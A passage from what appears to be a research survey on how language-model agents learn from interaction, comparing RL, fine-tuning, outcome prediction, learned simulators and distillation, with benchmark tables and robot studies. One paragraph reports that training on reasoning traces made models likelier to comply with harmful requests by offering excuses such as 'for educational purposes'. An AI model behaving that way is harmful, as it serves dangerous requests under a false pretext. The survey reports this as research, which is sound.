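Hou and colleagues also prove, for a simplified one-layer model, that RL spreads probability evenly over all the correct methods, while SFT favours those that are common in its data and may fail on problems that need a rare one. The proof assumes that RL follows the exact gradient of its expected reward, so it leaves out the hardest part of learning by trial and error, which is finding a rare method in the first place. In practice, RL can learn such a method only if the model happens to use it in one of its attempts.

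RL may have a further advantage in how it selects problems. If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ at a problem, GRPO calculates that attempt's advantage as

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}.$$

When two of eight attempts succeed and a success earns a reward of 1, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. When all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. RL therefore concentrates on problems of medium difficulty without anyone selecting them. According to Hou and colleagues, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes part of RL's better generalisation to this filter. Their own experiments support this explanation, since SFT generalised better when they left out problems that the model had never solved during RL, even though the dataset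 shrank to about 10,000 examples. A trainer can apply the same filter before SFT.

### Whose experience the learner needs

Mathematics is well suited to imitation because the problem statement contains everything the solver needs. The learner sees the same information as its teacher, so the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, which depends on hidden facts, does not arise. Nothing the model writes changes the problem or brings a new observation, so RL can teach it which lines of reasoning tend to succeed, but not the effects of actions, such as what "toggle" does to a box. Hou and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence about reasoning, but only indirect evidence about learning how an environment behaves.

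Their best data also depended on RL. One copy of Qwen2.5-7B first made about 138,000 attempts and received a reward for each. The trained copy then wrote new solutions, and a fresh copy learned from those. The fresh copy received no rewards and did not need to interact itself, but it relied on what the first copy had learned by interacting. The worked reasoning in Lin and colleagues' puzzles also came from a model trained with RL. Ren and colleagues got similar results when they replaced their teacher with DeepSeek-R1, another model that had learned to reason through RL.

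It is less clear why the RL-trained model was such a good teacher. It had practised, but it was also closely related to the learner, so its solutions probably resembled what the learner would have written anyway. Training the learner on correct solutions generated by Qwen2.5-7B before any RL could separate these explanations, but Hou and colleagues do not report such an experiment. Building that dataset would still require the model to make attempts and someone to check them, but the model would not need to be updated along the way.

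A model trained to imitate an agent may also inherit only part of what the agent learned, as Carta and colleagues' clone of their RL agent did. The teacher does not always need to have learned by acting. For Sokoban with renamed commands, training on moves from a search program was enough. But that program had the rules of the game, and for many real environments nobody can write the rules down.

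### Losing old skills and gaining new ones

After training on Chu and colleagues' text navigation task, the RL model's accuracy under the new rules was 90.5 percentage points higher than the SFT model's. RL had raised the starting model's accuracy by 11 points, while SFT had lowered it by 79.5. The result is therefore mainly evidence that SFT can make a model lose abilities it already had, and much weaker evidence that RL taught it something general about directions.

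Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied forgetting directly. They used SFT and RL to train Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can in simulation. They then tested old skills, such as general knowledge and programming for the language model and opening and closing drawers for the robot. Because the amount of forgetting depends on the training settings, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new skill and keeping the old ones. RL improved the new skill while leaving the old ones almost unchanged. SFT reached similar levels on the new task, but the models lost a substantial part of their old skills.

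They found that they could predict the loss from how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task. If $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\pi$ the model afterwards, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over prompts $x$ from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

A small image task shows why the two methods differ. A network sees a handwritten digit and must answer with any even digit if the image is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. Suppose that, for an image of a 4, it answers "4" with a probability of 0.70, "0" with 0.10 and an odd digit with 0.20. Training could change these probabilities to 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, or to 0.09, 0.90 and 0.01. Either way, the network is right 99 per cent of the time, but the divergence from the original probabilities is 0.43 in the first case and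 1.82 in the second. RL tends towards the first solution because it reinforces correct answers that the network already gives. SFT moves the network towards the labels it is given, so labelling every even image "0" forces the larger change.

In this task, the divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, whichever method the researchers had used. In the language models it accounted for 71 per cent. When the researchers used the correct labels that required the smallest change, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off. A learner can thus gain this benefit too, provided its training data stay close to what it would have produced itself.

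Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether RL causes less forgetting because the model learns from failures, as another group had proposed. A variant of RL that used only successes also kept the model close to the original, so they attribute the reduced forgetting to training on the model's own current answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise reports that on-policy methods cause less forgetting than SFT.

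Researchers still disagree about how much more forgetting SFT causes than RL. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that SFT causes far less forgetting than researchers believe. Trainers usually keep the version of a model that does best on the new task, and training for the last small gains on that task can cause severe forgetting. This happens with both SFT and self-distillation, a way of learning from demonstrations that uses the model's own outputs. Choosing the version more carefully may not remove the whole difference, since RL still did better when Shenfeld and colleagues compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and retaining old abilities.

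To separate retention from the learning of new abilities, Ren and colleagues started with models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. A single round of training still made these models both better at science and programming and more likely to comply with harmful requests. After training on full reasoning, 67.3 per cent of answers to such requests contained an excuse for helping, such as "for educational purposes". The figure was 6.3 per cent before training, and 31.0 per cent after training on the same problems with only the final solutions.

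## Learning from consequences without reward

Full reinforcement learning exposes a model to its own mistakes, rewards it and lets it explore. Newer experiments add these elements separately. Many train the model to predict how the environment will respond to an action. Ordinary RL agents receive these responses at every step but use them only as context for choosing their next action.

### Trying what the expert did not do

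In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) expose a model to the consequences of departing from an expert's recorded actions. For each situation $s_i$ in the recordings, the model proposes $K$ alternatives to the expert's action. The researchers carry out each alternative $a_i^j$ and store the resulting state $s_i^j$. When booking a flight, for example, the model might enter an invalid date and get an error message, which recordings of successful bookings do not contain.

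They use these data in two ways. The first, implicit world modelling, trains the model to predict the results by maximising

$$\sum_{i,j}\log p_\theta(s_i^j\mid s_i,a_i^j).$$

The model also predicts what followed the expert's own actions, and then learns to copy the expert as in ordinary behavioral cloning. Both tasks use the same parameters, so what the model learns about outcomes can affect which action it chooses.

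The other method is self-reflection. The model sees what its own action and the expert's action led to, and writes an explanation of why the expert's was better. It then learns to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action. Suppose a customer in an online shop has a budget of $20. The expert clicks on a $15 blue shirt, and the model proposes a $30 red one. The explanation might be that the red shirt is the right colour but costs too much.

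Neither method uses a reward from the environment, but the expert's recordings still show what counts as success. The self-reflection prompt is even written on the assumption that the expert chose better.

Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, as success rates in per cent, except for SearchQA, where the score measures overlap with the correct answer:

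| Environment | Before training | Cloning | Predicting outcomes, then cloning | Cloning with self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 25.0 | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld | 3.1 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 0.0 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (software tools) | 6.7 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 6.0 | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
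| SearchQA (questions that need a search) | 21.0 | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.0 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 0.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods beat cloning in every environment with every model, though sometimes by less than one point. Predicting outcomes helped most where actions have regular effects, as in WebShop, while self-reflection helped most where a plan has to satisfy many conditions, as in TravelPlanner.

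The gain was even larger on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks. Llama-3.1-8B trained only by behavioural cloning scored 63.3 per cent on these, down from 80.5 on familiar tasks, while the version that had also learned to predict outcomes scored 78.1, down from 85.9.

Two controls help to show that outcomes matter. In one, the model wrote reasons for the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, and training on these reasons lowered its WebShop score from 47.3 to 25.0. In the other, direct preference optimisation taught the model to favour the expert's action over its own alternative, without using the alternative's outcome. It scored 53.1, against about 58 for the two methods that used outcomes. The methods ranked in the same order in ALFWorld. However, training in the second control collapsed within tens of steps, and the researchers report the best score before the collapse. Better training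 settings might have narrowed the difference.

It is less clear that the learner had to choose the alternatives itself. Implicit world modelling improved as the number of alternatives per situation grew, but another model could have proposed them. The benefit may come mostly from wider coverage, which also helped the taxi model that learned from random walks. Each alternative also begins in a situation the expert reached, so the training data include the result of one wrong click but not of three in a row.

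With early experience, the model needed fewer demonstrations. In WebShop, one eighth of the demonstrations was enough to beat a model trained by imitation on all of them, and in ALFWorld half was enough.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the models further with GRPO in WebShop, ALFWorld and SearchQA, using identical settings. Models that had learned from outcomes ended with better results than those that had only cloned the expert. Their lead grew during RL in ALFWorld and narrowed in some other cases, but never reversed. Models trained with GRPO without any earlier training in the environment did worst. So adding a reward later didn't make up for skipping the training on consequences, at least within the length of these runs.

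### Predicting what the terminal will print

In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) trained language models to do tasks in a terminal, a text window where a user types commands and reads the computer's output. The tasks included processing data and repairing programs, and automatic tests checked the results. Under ordinary GRPO, only the tokens the model wrote contribute to the loss. With Qwen3-8B, often fewer than 15 per cent of attempts succeeded, so GRPO provided little training signal. Yet each failed attempt contains real error messages, file listings and test results.

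ECHO trains the model on those replies too. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{env}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{env}}=-\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{t\in O'}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $O$ is the set of positions that the environment's messages occupy in the record of an attempt. $O'$ leaves out standard warnings about badly formatted commands, which the model memorised within about 60 training steps. Suppose the agent runs a script and the terminal reports a missing file. If the attempt fails while others at the same task succeed, the first term makes the agent's commands less likely. The second term makes that error message more likely as a prediction after that command, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The model has already computed the necessary probabilities while processing the attempt, so ECHO needs no additional attempts and little extra computation.

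The weight $\lambda$ has to be small. Shrivastava and colleagues used 0.05. At 0.1 the agents stopped improving or got worse, and at 0.2 some collapsed into making attempts whose replies were easy to predict but useless for the task.

They trained each model for 500 steps. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded on four sets of tasks: new tasks of the kind used in training, an internal set from other sources, and two public sets, TBLite and TerminalBench-2.0. The cloned model is Qwen3-8B after supervised fine-tuning on about 15,000 demonstrations by a stronger model, GLM-4.6.

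| Model | Training kind | Internal set | TBLite | TerminalBench-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 34.2 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 1.57 |
| Qwen3-8B, then GRPO | 54.9 | 16.2 | 9.5 | 2.70 |
| Qwen3-8B, then ECHO | 63.7 | 18.9 | 11.4 | 5.17 |
| Cloned model | 38.5 | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.62 |
| Cloned model, then GRPO | 63.5 | 18.8 | 11.6 | 7.64 |
| Cloned model, then ECHO | 73.1 | 22.7 | 12.9 | 7.87 |

On the first two sets, ECHO without demonstrations matched cloning followed by GRPO. On TerminalBench-2.0, it closed only half the gap between GRPO alone and cloning followed by GRPO. In 445 attempts (five at each of 89 tasks), Qwen3-8B succeeded 12 times after GRPO and 23 times after ECHO. The cloned model succeeded 25 times before any RL and 34 times after GRPO. These counts are small, so "half" is a rough estimate, though a larger model, Qwen3-14B, also did about twice as well with ECHO as with GRPO.

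Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach both how a terminal responds and which strategy to follow, such as what to try first and when to stop. Prediction can replace demonstrations for learning how the terminal responds, but not for learning the strategy. This is plausible because an agent that learns from the replies to its own commands gets no information about a useful command it never tries.

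### Control without prediction

To measure prediction separately, Shrivastava and colleagues took 2,168 attempts by another model, Qwen3-32B, and calculated the probability each agent assigned to the terminal's actual output. They report the average of $-\log p$ per token, which falls as predictions improve. For Qwen3-8B, ECHO lowered this average from 0.29 to 0.07 on tasks like those in training, equivalent to raising the probability of the correct token from about 75 to 93 per cent. On the internal set, ECHO lowered it from 0.46 to 0.32.

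GRPO alone barely changed these figures, even though it raised the success rate on the first set from 34.2 to 54.9 per cent. An agent can therefore become much better at controlling an environment without becoming better at predicting how the environment will respond. Functional grounding includes both abilities, but the success rate measures only control.

GRPO may still have taught the agents something about consequences. Much of what a terminal prints, such as the names in a long list of files, has no bearing on the task, so an agent could learn the few consequences it needs and still be unable to write out everything the terminal prints. The result is also consistent with Richens and colleagues' theorem that competent agents contain world models, because the theorem applies to agents that come close to the best possible performance on long sequences of goals, and these agents were far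 from that.

Prediction doesn't guarantee control either. Li and colleagues' Othello model, for example, makes legal but aimless moves. In a further experiment, Shrivastava and colleagues switched off the reward for their strongest 8-billion-parameter ECHO agent and trained it for up to 100 more steps on prediction alone. The agent continued to act but received no signal about whether it had succeeded.

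| Tasks it practised on | Change in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Python scripts | +10.0 |
| Internal set | +5.2 |
| Training kind | +3.8 |
| TBLite | −3.9 |

The gains are good evidence that consequences can improve an agent without reward. However, the agent had already learned from reward for 500 steps, so it had some idea of what to aim for. The figures also show the best result in each run, which makes them somewhat optimistic.

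For every kind of task except the one used in training, the researchers kept only attempts in which every command was valid, because otherwise the agent could learn to predict its own formatting errors. They suspect that performance on TBLite got worse because the terminal's replies give less information about what to do next. A Python error message often identifies the line to change, but many TBLite tasks depend on settings and running programs that the terminal does not display.

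### Whether the action has to match its result

Predicting any text might help an agent a little, for instance by keeping its language skills intact. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, using a method much like ECHO. They added prediction to GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B, then repeated the training with mismatched data. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over three seeds.

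| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO and predicting the true result of each action | 77.9 | 68.6 |
| GRPO and predicting results shuffled between actions | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| GRPO and predicting random tokens | 69.8 | 60.8 |

Shuffling the environment's replies preserves their wording but breaks the link between each action and its result. Most of the gain disappeared after shuffling, so the agents must have benefited mainly from learning which results follow which actions.

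Prediction helped most when rewards were rare. With GRPO alone, Llama-3.2-3B succeeded on 4.0 per cent of WebShop tasks, because it hardly ever earned a reward to learn from. Adding prediction raised its success rate to 62.2 per cent. Learning the effects of its actions allowed the model to succeed occasionally, and RL could then reinforce those successes.

Lu and colleagues had to change the loss, however. With the standard loss that ECHO uses, their agents scored 68.5 and 57.2, below GRPO alone. That loss pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability. If the correct token has probability $p$, the strength of the push is $1-p$, so a random product code with $p=0.01$ gets a push of 0.99, although no agent could predict it. Their replacement has a strength of $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.01 for the same code. They also ignore tokens that the model already predicts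 with a probability above 0.2, and reduce the weight of prediction as the agent's rewards rise. That weight can be as high as 1, compared with 0.05 in ECHO. This difference in weight might help to explain why the standard loss worked for ECHO but not for Lu and colleagues, though the formulas are not directly comparable.

### A model that plays its own environment

In *EnvACE* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the model acts as both agent and environment during training, with no replies from any outside environment. It writes a tool call, such as a request to look up a customer's booking, then writes the environment's reply and uses that reply to choose its next action. At the end, an automatic check or another language model judges whether the attempt completed the task, and reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles.

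On $\tau^2$-Bench, which tests agents in customer service, Qwen3-8B averaged 31.2 per cent after ordinary GRPO and 36.7 per cent after EnvACE. With separate models for the two roles, the average was 35.5 per cent, so sharing the parameters contributed only a small part of the gain. Compared with the untrained model, EnvACE raised success from 28.0 to 44.0 per cent on airline tasks but lowered it from 20.8 to 17.3 per cent on telephone and internet services.

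The model can also rehearse a task privately before acting. With two rehearsals, its average score across $\tau^2$-Bench and a set of tool-use tasks rose from 36.7 to 40.9 per cent. When the untrained model did the rehearsing, the average was 36.8 per cent, so the improvement came from better rehearsals rather than extra computation.

EnvACE lets the model practise and make mistakes, but the model also guesses the consequences. If it wrongly expects that toggling a box opens it, its invented environment will probably confirm the error. The reward does little to prevent this, because both roles earn it when the task succeeds and neither earns anything for an accurate reply. Xu and colleagues warn that a rehearsed reply "is a model prediction and not a verified fact about the world". The model's gains must come from knowledge it already had and from the judge's verdicts. It may be learning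 to use that knowledge when it acts, which would narrow the gap between what it knows and what it does without adding new facts.

### Simulators learned from recordings

A separate model can stand in for the environment after training on recordings of real interactions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes two such models, the larger with 397 billion parameters. Given the history of an attempt and the agent's latest action, they predict the next response from a terminal, a search engine, a phone or one of four other kinds of environment. They were trained on more than 10 million recorded trajectories, which came from agents the team ran in real software, its earlier work on other models, and public sources such as recordings of terminal sessions.

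The simulator's predictions are far from perfect. A judge that compared them with real replies gave the larger model 58.7 points out of 100, slightly more than the 58.3 it gave GPT-5.4, a general model. The larger model scored only 37.8 on search results.

Agents could still learn from the simulator. The team created 4,000 simulated versions of OpenClaw, a platform where agents handle email, files and calendars, and used RL to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model in them. The model's score on the QwenClawBench test rose from 47.9 to 55.0. When Qwen3.6-Plus, which lacked the simulator's special training, simulated the environment instead, the score was almost unchanged at 47.8. The agent could act, make mistakes and earn rewards with either simulator, so practice alone was not enough. The improvement seems to have depended on how accurately the simulator responded to the agent's actions.

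On Tool Decathlon, a benchmark of multi-step work with software tools, training in the plain simulation lowered an agent's score from 32.4 to 31.5. The team then gave the simulator a description of each environment's hidden state, the result required for success and the errors it should introduce, and the score rose to 36.1. They drew these instructions from successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in real environments.

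The team compared simulated practice with real practice on web research. For the simulated practice, they invented worlds, such as one in which 430 people have moved to Mars by 2030, and had the simulator write search results about them, so the agent had to search rather than answer from memory. Over 60 training steps, its score on WideSearch, a benchmark of real research tasks, rose from 34.0 to 50.3. An agent trained with a live search engine for the same number of steps reached 45.6.

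The advantage of training with the simulator came at least partly from a deliberately harder environment, so it does not show that simulated consequences are better than real ones. The team had instructed the simulator to give only part of the answer in each search result, so the agent learned to open the full pages more often, going from 2.5 times per attempt at the start to 4.0 at the end. With the live search engine, the number fell to 1.5 because real results often contained enough information. A trainer might get some of the same benefit by shortening the results of a real search engine.

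### Whether a learned simulator counts as interaction

Practising in a simulator counts as interaction for the agent because it acts, receives an observation that depends on its action, and can get into trouble through its own mistakes. BabyAI-Text is also a simulation, but its program defines what happens in the game, so there is no separate original it could differ from. Qwen-AgentWorld imitates terminals and websites that exist independently, and its replies may differ from theirs. An agent trained there becomes functionally grounded in the simulator first, and in the real environment only as far as the two agree. Tests in real environments suggest that they often agreed well enough.

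The simulator learned the consequences of actions from recordings, so a person or program had to take those actions first. *WebWorld*, a simulator for browsing agents, similarly learned from over a million real browsing sessions. In these simulators, an agent can practise with what the recordings contain, including in combinations that nobody recorded, but it cannot learn how a website responds to something that neither the recordings nor the simulator's other training covers.

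A third source is a program that somebody writes. *Agent World Model* describes a system that generates 1,000 environments as code, each with a database, so that a booking the agent cancels stays cancelled. This makes them behave more consistently than a language model simulating an environment. Like the search program that supplied moves for Sokoban, the method works where someone can write down the rules.

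The Qwen Team also used prediction to train an agent directly, which is more relevant to whether a model has to act. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model that could already use tools to predict the next reply in recorded attempts. The training used RL, but the model was rewarded for accurate predictions, called no tools and never saw the result of an action of its own. The team then tested it as an agent without further training.

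| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench-2.0 | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder repairs) | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval (everyday digital tasks) | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| BFCL v4 (calling software functions) | 62.3 | 71.3 |

The prediction training did not include the last three kinds of task. One TerminalBench task shows how prediction can help. The agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server rejected messages to it. Before the training, the model predicted that the server would decide where to send a message before checking whether the recipient existed, and it kept changing the delivery settings until time ran out. After the training, it correctly predicted that the check came first, added the address to the list of known recipients and solved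 the task. Across TerminalBench attempts, the share of the model's explicit predictions that came true rose from 69.9 to 78.3 per cent.

This is strong evidence that a model can learn usefully from the consequences of other agents' actions. It is weaker evidence about why the scores rose, since training a model to reason carefully about long records may help with many tasks. A control with shuffled actions and replies, like Lu and colleagues', would show how much of the gain depends on knowledge of the environments.

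### A teacher for the learner's own attempts

On-policy distillation does the reverse, giving the learner its own mistakes without asking it to predict consequences. The method comes from *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), and its subtitle is "Learning from Self-Generated Mistakes". A student model makes an attempt, and a stronger teacher model then scores every token of it. The student's training treats the following quantity as the advantage of token $y_t$:

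$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid c_t)}.$$

The fraction is the teacher's probability for the token divided by the student's, both given the context $c_t$, which is the prompt $x$ and everything the student has written so far. Suppose the green ball is directly in front of the agent and the student chooses "go forward". If we treat the command as a single token with a probability of 0.50 for the student and 0.05 for the teacher, the advantage is $\log 0.1\approx-2.3$, and training makes the command less likely in that situation.

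RL typically gives one score to the whole attempt. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* gives the example of a student that answers "21" to an arithmetic problem, which is wrong. From RL, the student learns that the answer is wrong, but not whether it made a mistake in the order of operations or in the sum. The teacher's scores can show where the mistake occurred. According to McKay's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, the company matched RL's results with roughly a tenth of the computation. That result was for mathematics, where the student has no environment to learn about.

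In tasks with many turns, as *Muted Distillation* (2026) explains, the prompt $x$ is the whole interaction so far, and the teacher scores the student's response in the current turn. Both models therefore read the environment's real replies. As in DAgger, the student determines which situations occur and the teacher supplies the target. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) justifies this approach by noting that training on the student's own attempts reduces the errors that build up after imitation.

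But the teacher's advice may be poor in those situations. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) reports that it becomes less reliable the further the student's attempt goes on. A teacher that would not have made the student's earlier mistakes may be poor at recovering from them. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that trainers must check the teacher's scores on text the student has written. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* adds that the two models need compatible ways of thinking, and that a teacher with higher scores does not help if it offers nothing the student hasn't already seen in training.

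On-policy distillation needs no reward, but the teacher may have learned to act through RL. If so, the student's training still depends on the rewards used to train the teacher.

### The ingredients of each method

In the table, random variation in the agents' actions counts as only partial freedom to experiment, because none of these methods lets an agent plan an experiment to answer its own question.

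| Method | Consequences | Learner's own mistakes | Reward | Freedom to experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early experience, predicting outcomes | Real, as a target | One step away from the expert's path | No, the expert's actions instead | Partly, several alternatives per situation |
| Early experience, self-reflection | Real, through explanations | One step away from the expert's path | No, the expert's actions instead | Partly, several alternatives per situation |
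| ECHO, and Lu and colleagues' co-training | Real, as a target | Yes | Yes | Partly, by chance |
| ECHO with the reward switched off | Real, as a target | Yes | Only in earlier training | Partly, by chance |
| EnvACE | The model's own guesses | Yes, in an imagined environment | Yes, from a check or a judge | Partly, in an imagined environment |
| RL in the Qwen-AgentWorld simulator | Simulated, in the prompt and through later rewards | Yes | Yes | Partly, by chance |
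| Predicting replies in Qwen-AgentWorld's recordings | Real, from other agents' actions, as a target | No | Only for accurate predictions | No |
| On-policy distillation | Real, in the prompt only | Yes | No, the teacher's scores instead | Partly, by chance |

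## Evidence from agent benchmarks, robots and deployed systems

Commercial models combine most of these kinds of training. Their developers start with text and images, add demonstrations and then use RL in many environments, but publish few details of how they combine them. When such a model does well in a simulated kitchen or with a robot arm, the result reflects all of its training, so it doesn't show how much of the ability came from acting. Tests of finished systems can still show where functional grounding is weak, and a few also remove feedback or practice while the model is in use.

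### Judging whether an action is possible

*GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice that an action is impossible, or that it needs a tool or a helper. In one example, an agent has to clear a workbench. It can lift a coffee mug, but a 50-kilogram cable spool exceeds its load limit, and it can use the action "clean" on a coffee stain only while it holds a cloth. The instruction mentions none of this, so the agent has to work it out from the text environment.

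The tasks fall into seven categories. These are success rates in per cent, with the last column for Qwen2.5-3B after SFT:

| Category | Example | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-3B | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | Put a certain cup on a certain table | 95.3 | 91.1 | 94.1 | 0.6 | 76.3 |
| Explicit collaboration | Two named agents open a heavy cabinet together | 92.5 | 82.0 | 92.0 | 8.5 | 22.5 |
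| Tool use | Clean the table | 89.9 | 82.3 | 85.8 | 1.8 | 45.0 |
| Attribute reasoning | Move the heaviest cup | 55.7 | 56.3 | 41.9 | 0.6 | 33.5 |
| Implicit collaboration | Move a table that is too heavy for one agent | 91.0 | 63.0 | 84.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Compound reasoning | Clean the heaviest table | 79.4 | 67.1 | 70.6 | 2.9 | 36.5 |
| Compound collaboration | Repair a television together, using a tool | 53.0 | 36.0 | 48.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

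The abstract by Wang and colleagues reports that agents succeed 85 to 96 per cent of the time when the instruction fully specifies the action, and 29 to 53 per cent when whether the action is possible depends on facts the instruction omits. The second range matches the scores for compound collaboration, which combines several difficulties, so comparing explicit with implicit collaboration is fairer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.5 when the instruction explicitly called for cooperation and 91.0 when the model had to recognise that one agent was not strong enough. For the best models, recognising this limit on an agent's strength is no longer the main problem.

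Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 20,346 examples from 1,942 optimal attempts by the larger Qwen2.5-72B. The small model learned to follow commands and fetch tools, but its score for implicit collaboration rose only from 1.5 to 5.5. They conclude that imitation teaches an agent how to carry out actions but not when it needs a partner.

This may be only part of the explanation. The fine-tuned model also failed more than three quarters of the explicit collaboration tasks, so it worked badly with a partner even when told to collaborate. The recordings were also unlikely to teach it much about limits, because the teacher could see the whole environment and the researchers kept only optimal attempts, which presumably never show an agent failing to lift something and then asking for help. The researchers didn't train a comparable model by RL, so the experiment doesn't show that acting would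 have taught it more.

Comparing the two DeepSeek models gives a better hint about the effect of training. They share a base model, but R1 received much more RL, largely on mathematics and programming problems. R1 scored 21.5 points higher on implicit collaboration and 14.4 points lower on attribute reasoning. A model may therefore get better at judging what an agent can do even if the model hasn't practised in a similar environment. But R1 also wrote at least ten times as much text per attempt, and this longer reasoning could explain the gain.

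More information did not always help. Giving Qwen2.5-72B a complete description of the environment raised its tool-use score from 56.4 to 84.0 per cent, because it no longer had to search for tools, but lowered its implicit collaboration score from 65.4 to 42.5 per cent. The researchers think the many irrelevant details made it harder to identify the weight that mattered.

### From choosing skills to moving the robot

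Google's SayCan kept knowledge of language and knowledge of the robot in separate models. Ahn and colleagues described it in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022). A language model estimated how well each of the robot's skills would serve as the next step. A second model, which had learned by RL, estimated whether the skill would succeed in the robot's current situation. The robot then chose the skill with the highest product:

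$$p_{\text{language}}(\text{skill}\mid\text{instruction})\times p_{\text{success}}(\text{skill}\mid\text{situation}).$$

Suppose someone has spilled a drink, and the language model gives "pick up the sponge" a score of 0.5 and "find a sponge" a score of 0.3. If no sponge is within reach, their chances of success might be 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying each score by its chance of success gives 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

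SayCan pairs a language model with a second model trained on experience of acting. In a test kitchen, it chose a suitable plan for 84 per cent of 101 instructions, compared with 67 per cent without the second model. Training on text was therefore enough for the language model to plan correctly in most cases, and adding the second model roughly halved the errors.

Google later combined the two kinds of knowledge in one network. To build RT-2, a model from July 2023, the company took a language model that could also process images and trained it to produce robot actions directly (Lee, 2026, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*). Researchers call such systems vision-language-action models.

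General-purpose models can now do some of this without a separate estimate of what the robot can do. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) connected GPT-6 Astra to a two-armed robot in two ways. The model succeeded in 25 per cent of attempts at a simple test when it chose from text descriptions of preset motions, but in 90 per cent of attempts at a harder test when it worked from camera images and directed the movements itself. The same model can therefore look well or badly grounded depending on its inputs and available commands.

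*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on several robots. Models directing a simulated arm's movements step by step in kitchen tasks succeeded at most 5.5 per cent of the time. No model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor. Controlling a legged robot's joints in real time would take about 83 decisions per second, and the models managed fewer than one, so the researchers paused the simulation while the models produced each decision.

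The language models did much better when they supervised a controller that already knew how to walk or grasp, but success then depends partly on the controller's training. When the controller was a vision-language-action model for the robot arm, adding a language model as supervisor usually made results worse, although the strongest language models helped with tasks the controller could not do alone.

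Berman and colleagues also had the models either write a control program or train a new controller by RL. Nearly all did worse with RL on simple control problems. The exception was GPT-5.4 in TwinFlipper, a game invented for the study in which flippers keep a ball in the air. GPT-5.4 was the only model that consistently trained a good controller for it. The worse results with RL are weak evidence against learning by acting, because the models also had to design the reward and the training environment, and a poor design could ruin the result.

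### What a model can learn during use

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test with a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The language models work as coding agents, writing and running programs to move the robot. For each of ten household and industrial tasks, a model first gets five practice episodes, each in a new scene. The testers then keep only the files it wrote, such as notes and code.

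The model starts each of ten scored episodes with a copy of those files, in a different room with different lighting and task details. It can look through the camera and change its approach during an episode, but it carries nothing it learns over to the next. Practice thus improves the model's notes and programs without changing its parameters.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Forty of its successes came from four tasks in which it never failed: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart, and walking. Every model succeeded in all the walking episodes. Astra succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks. No model put any laundry into the washing machine, and across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher in 90 episodes.

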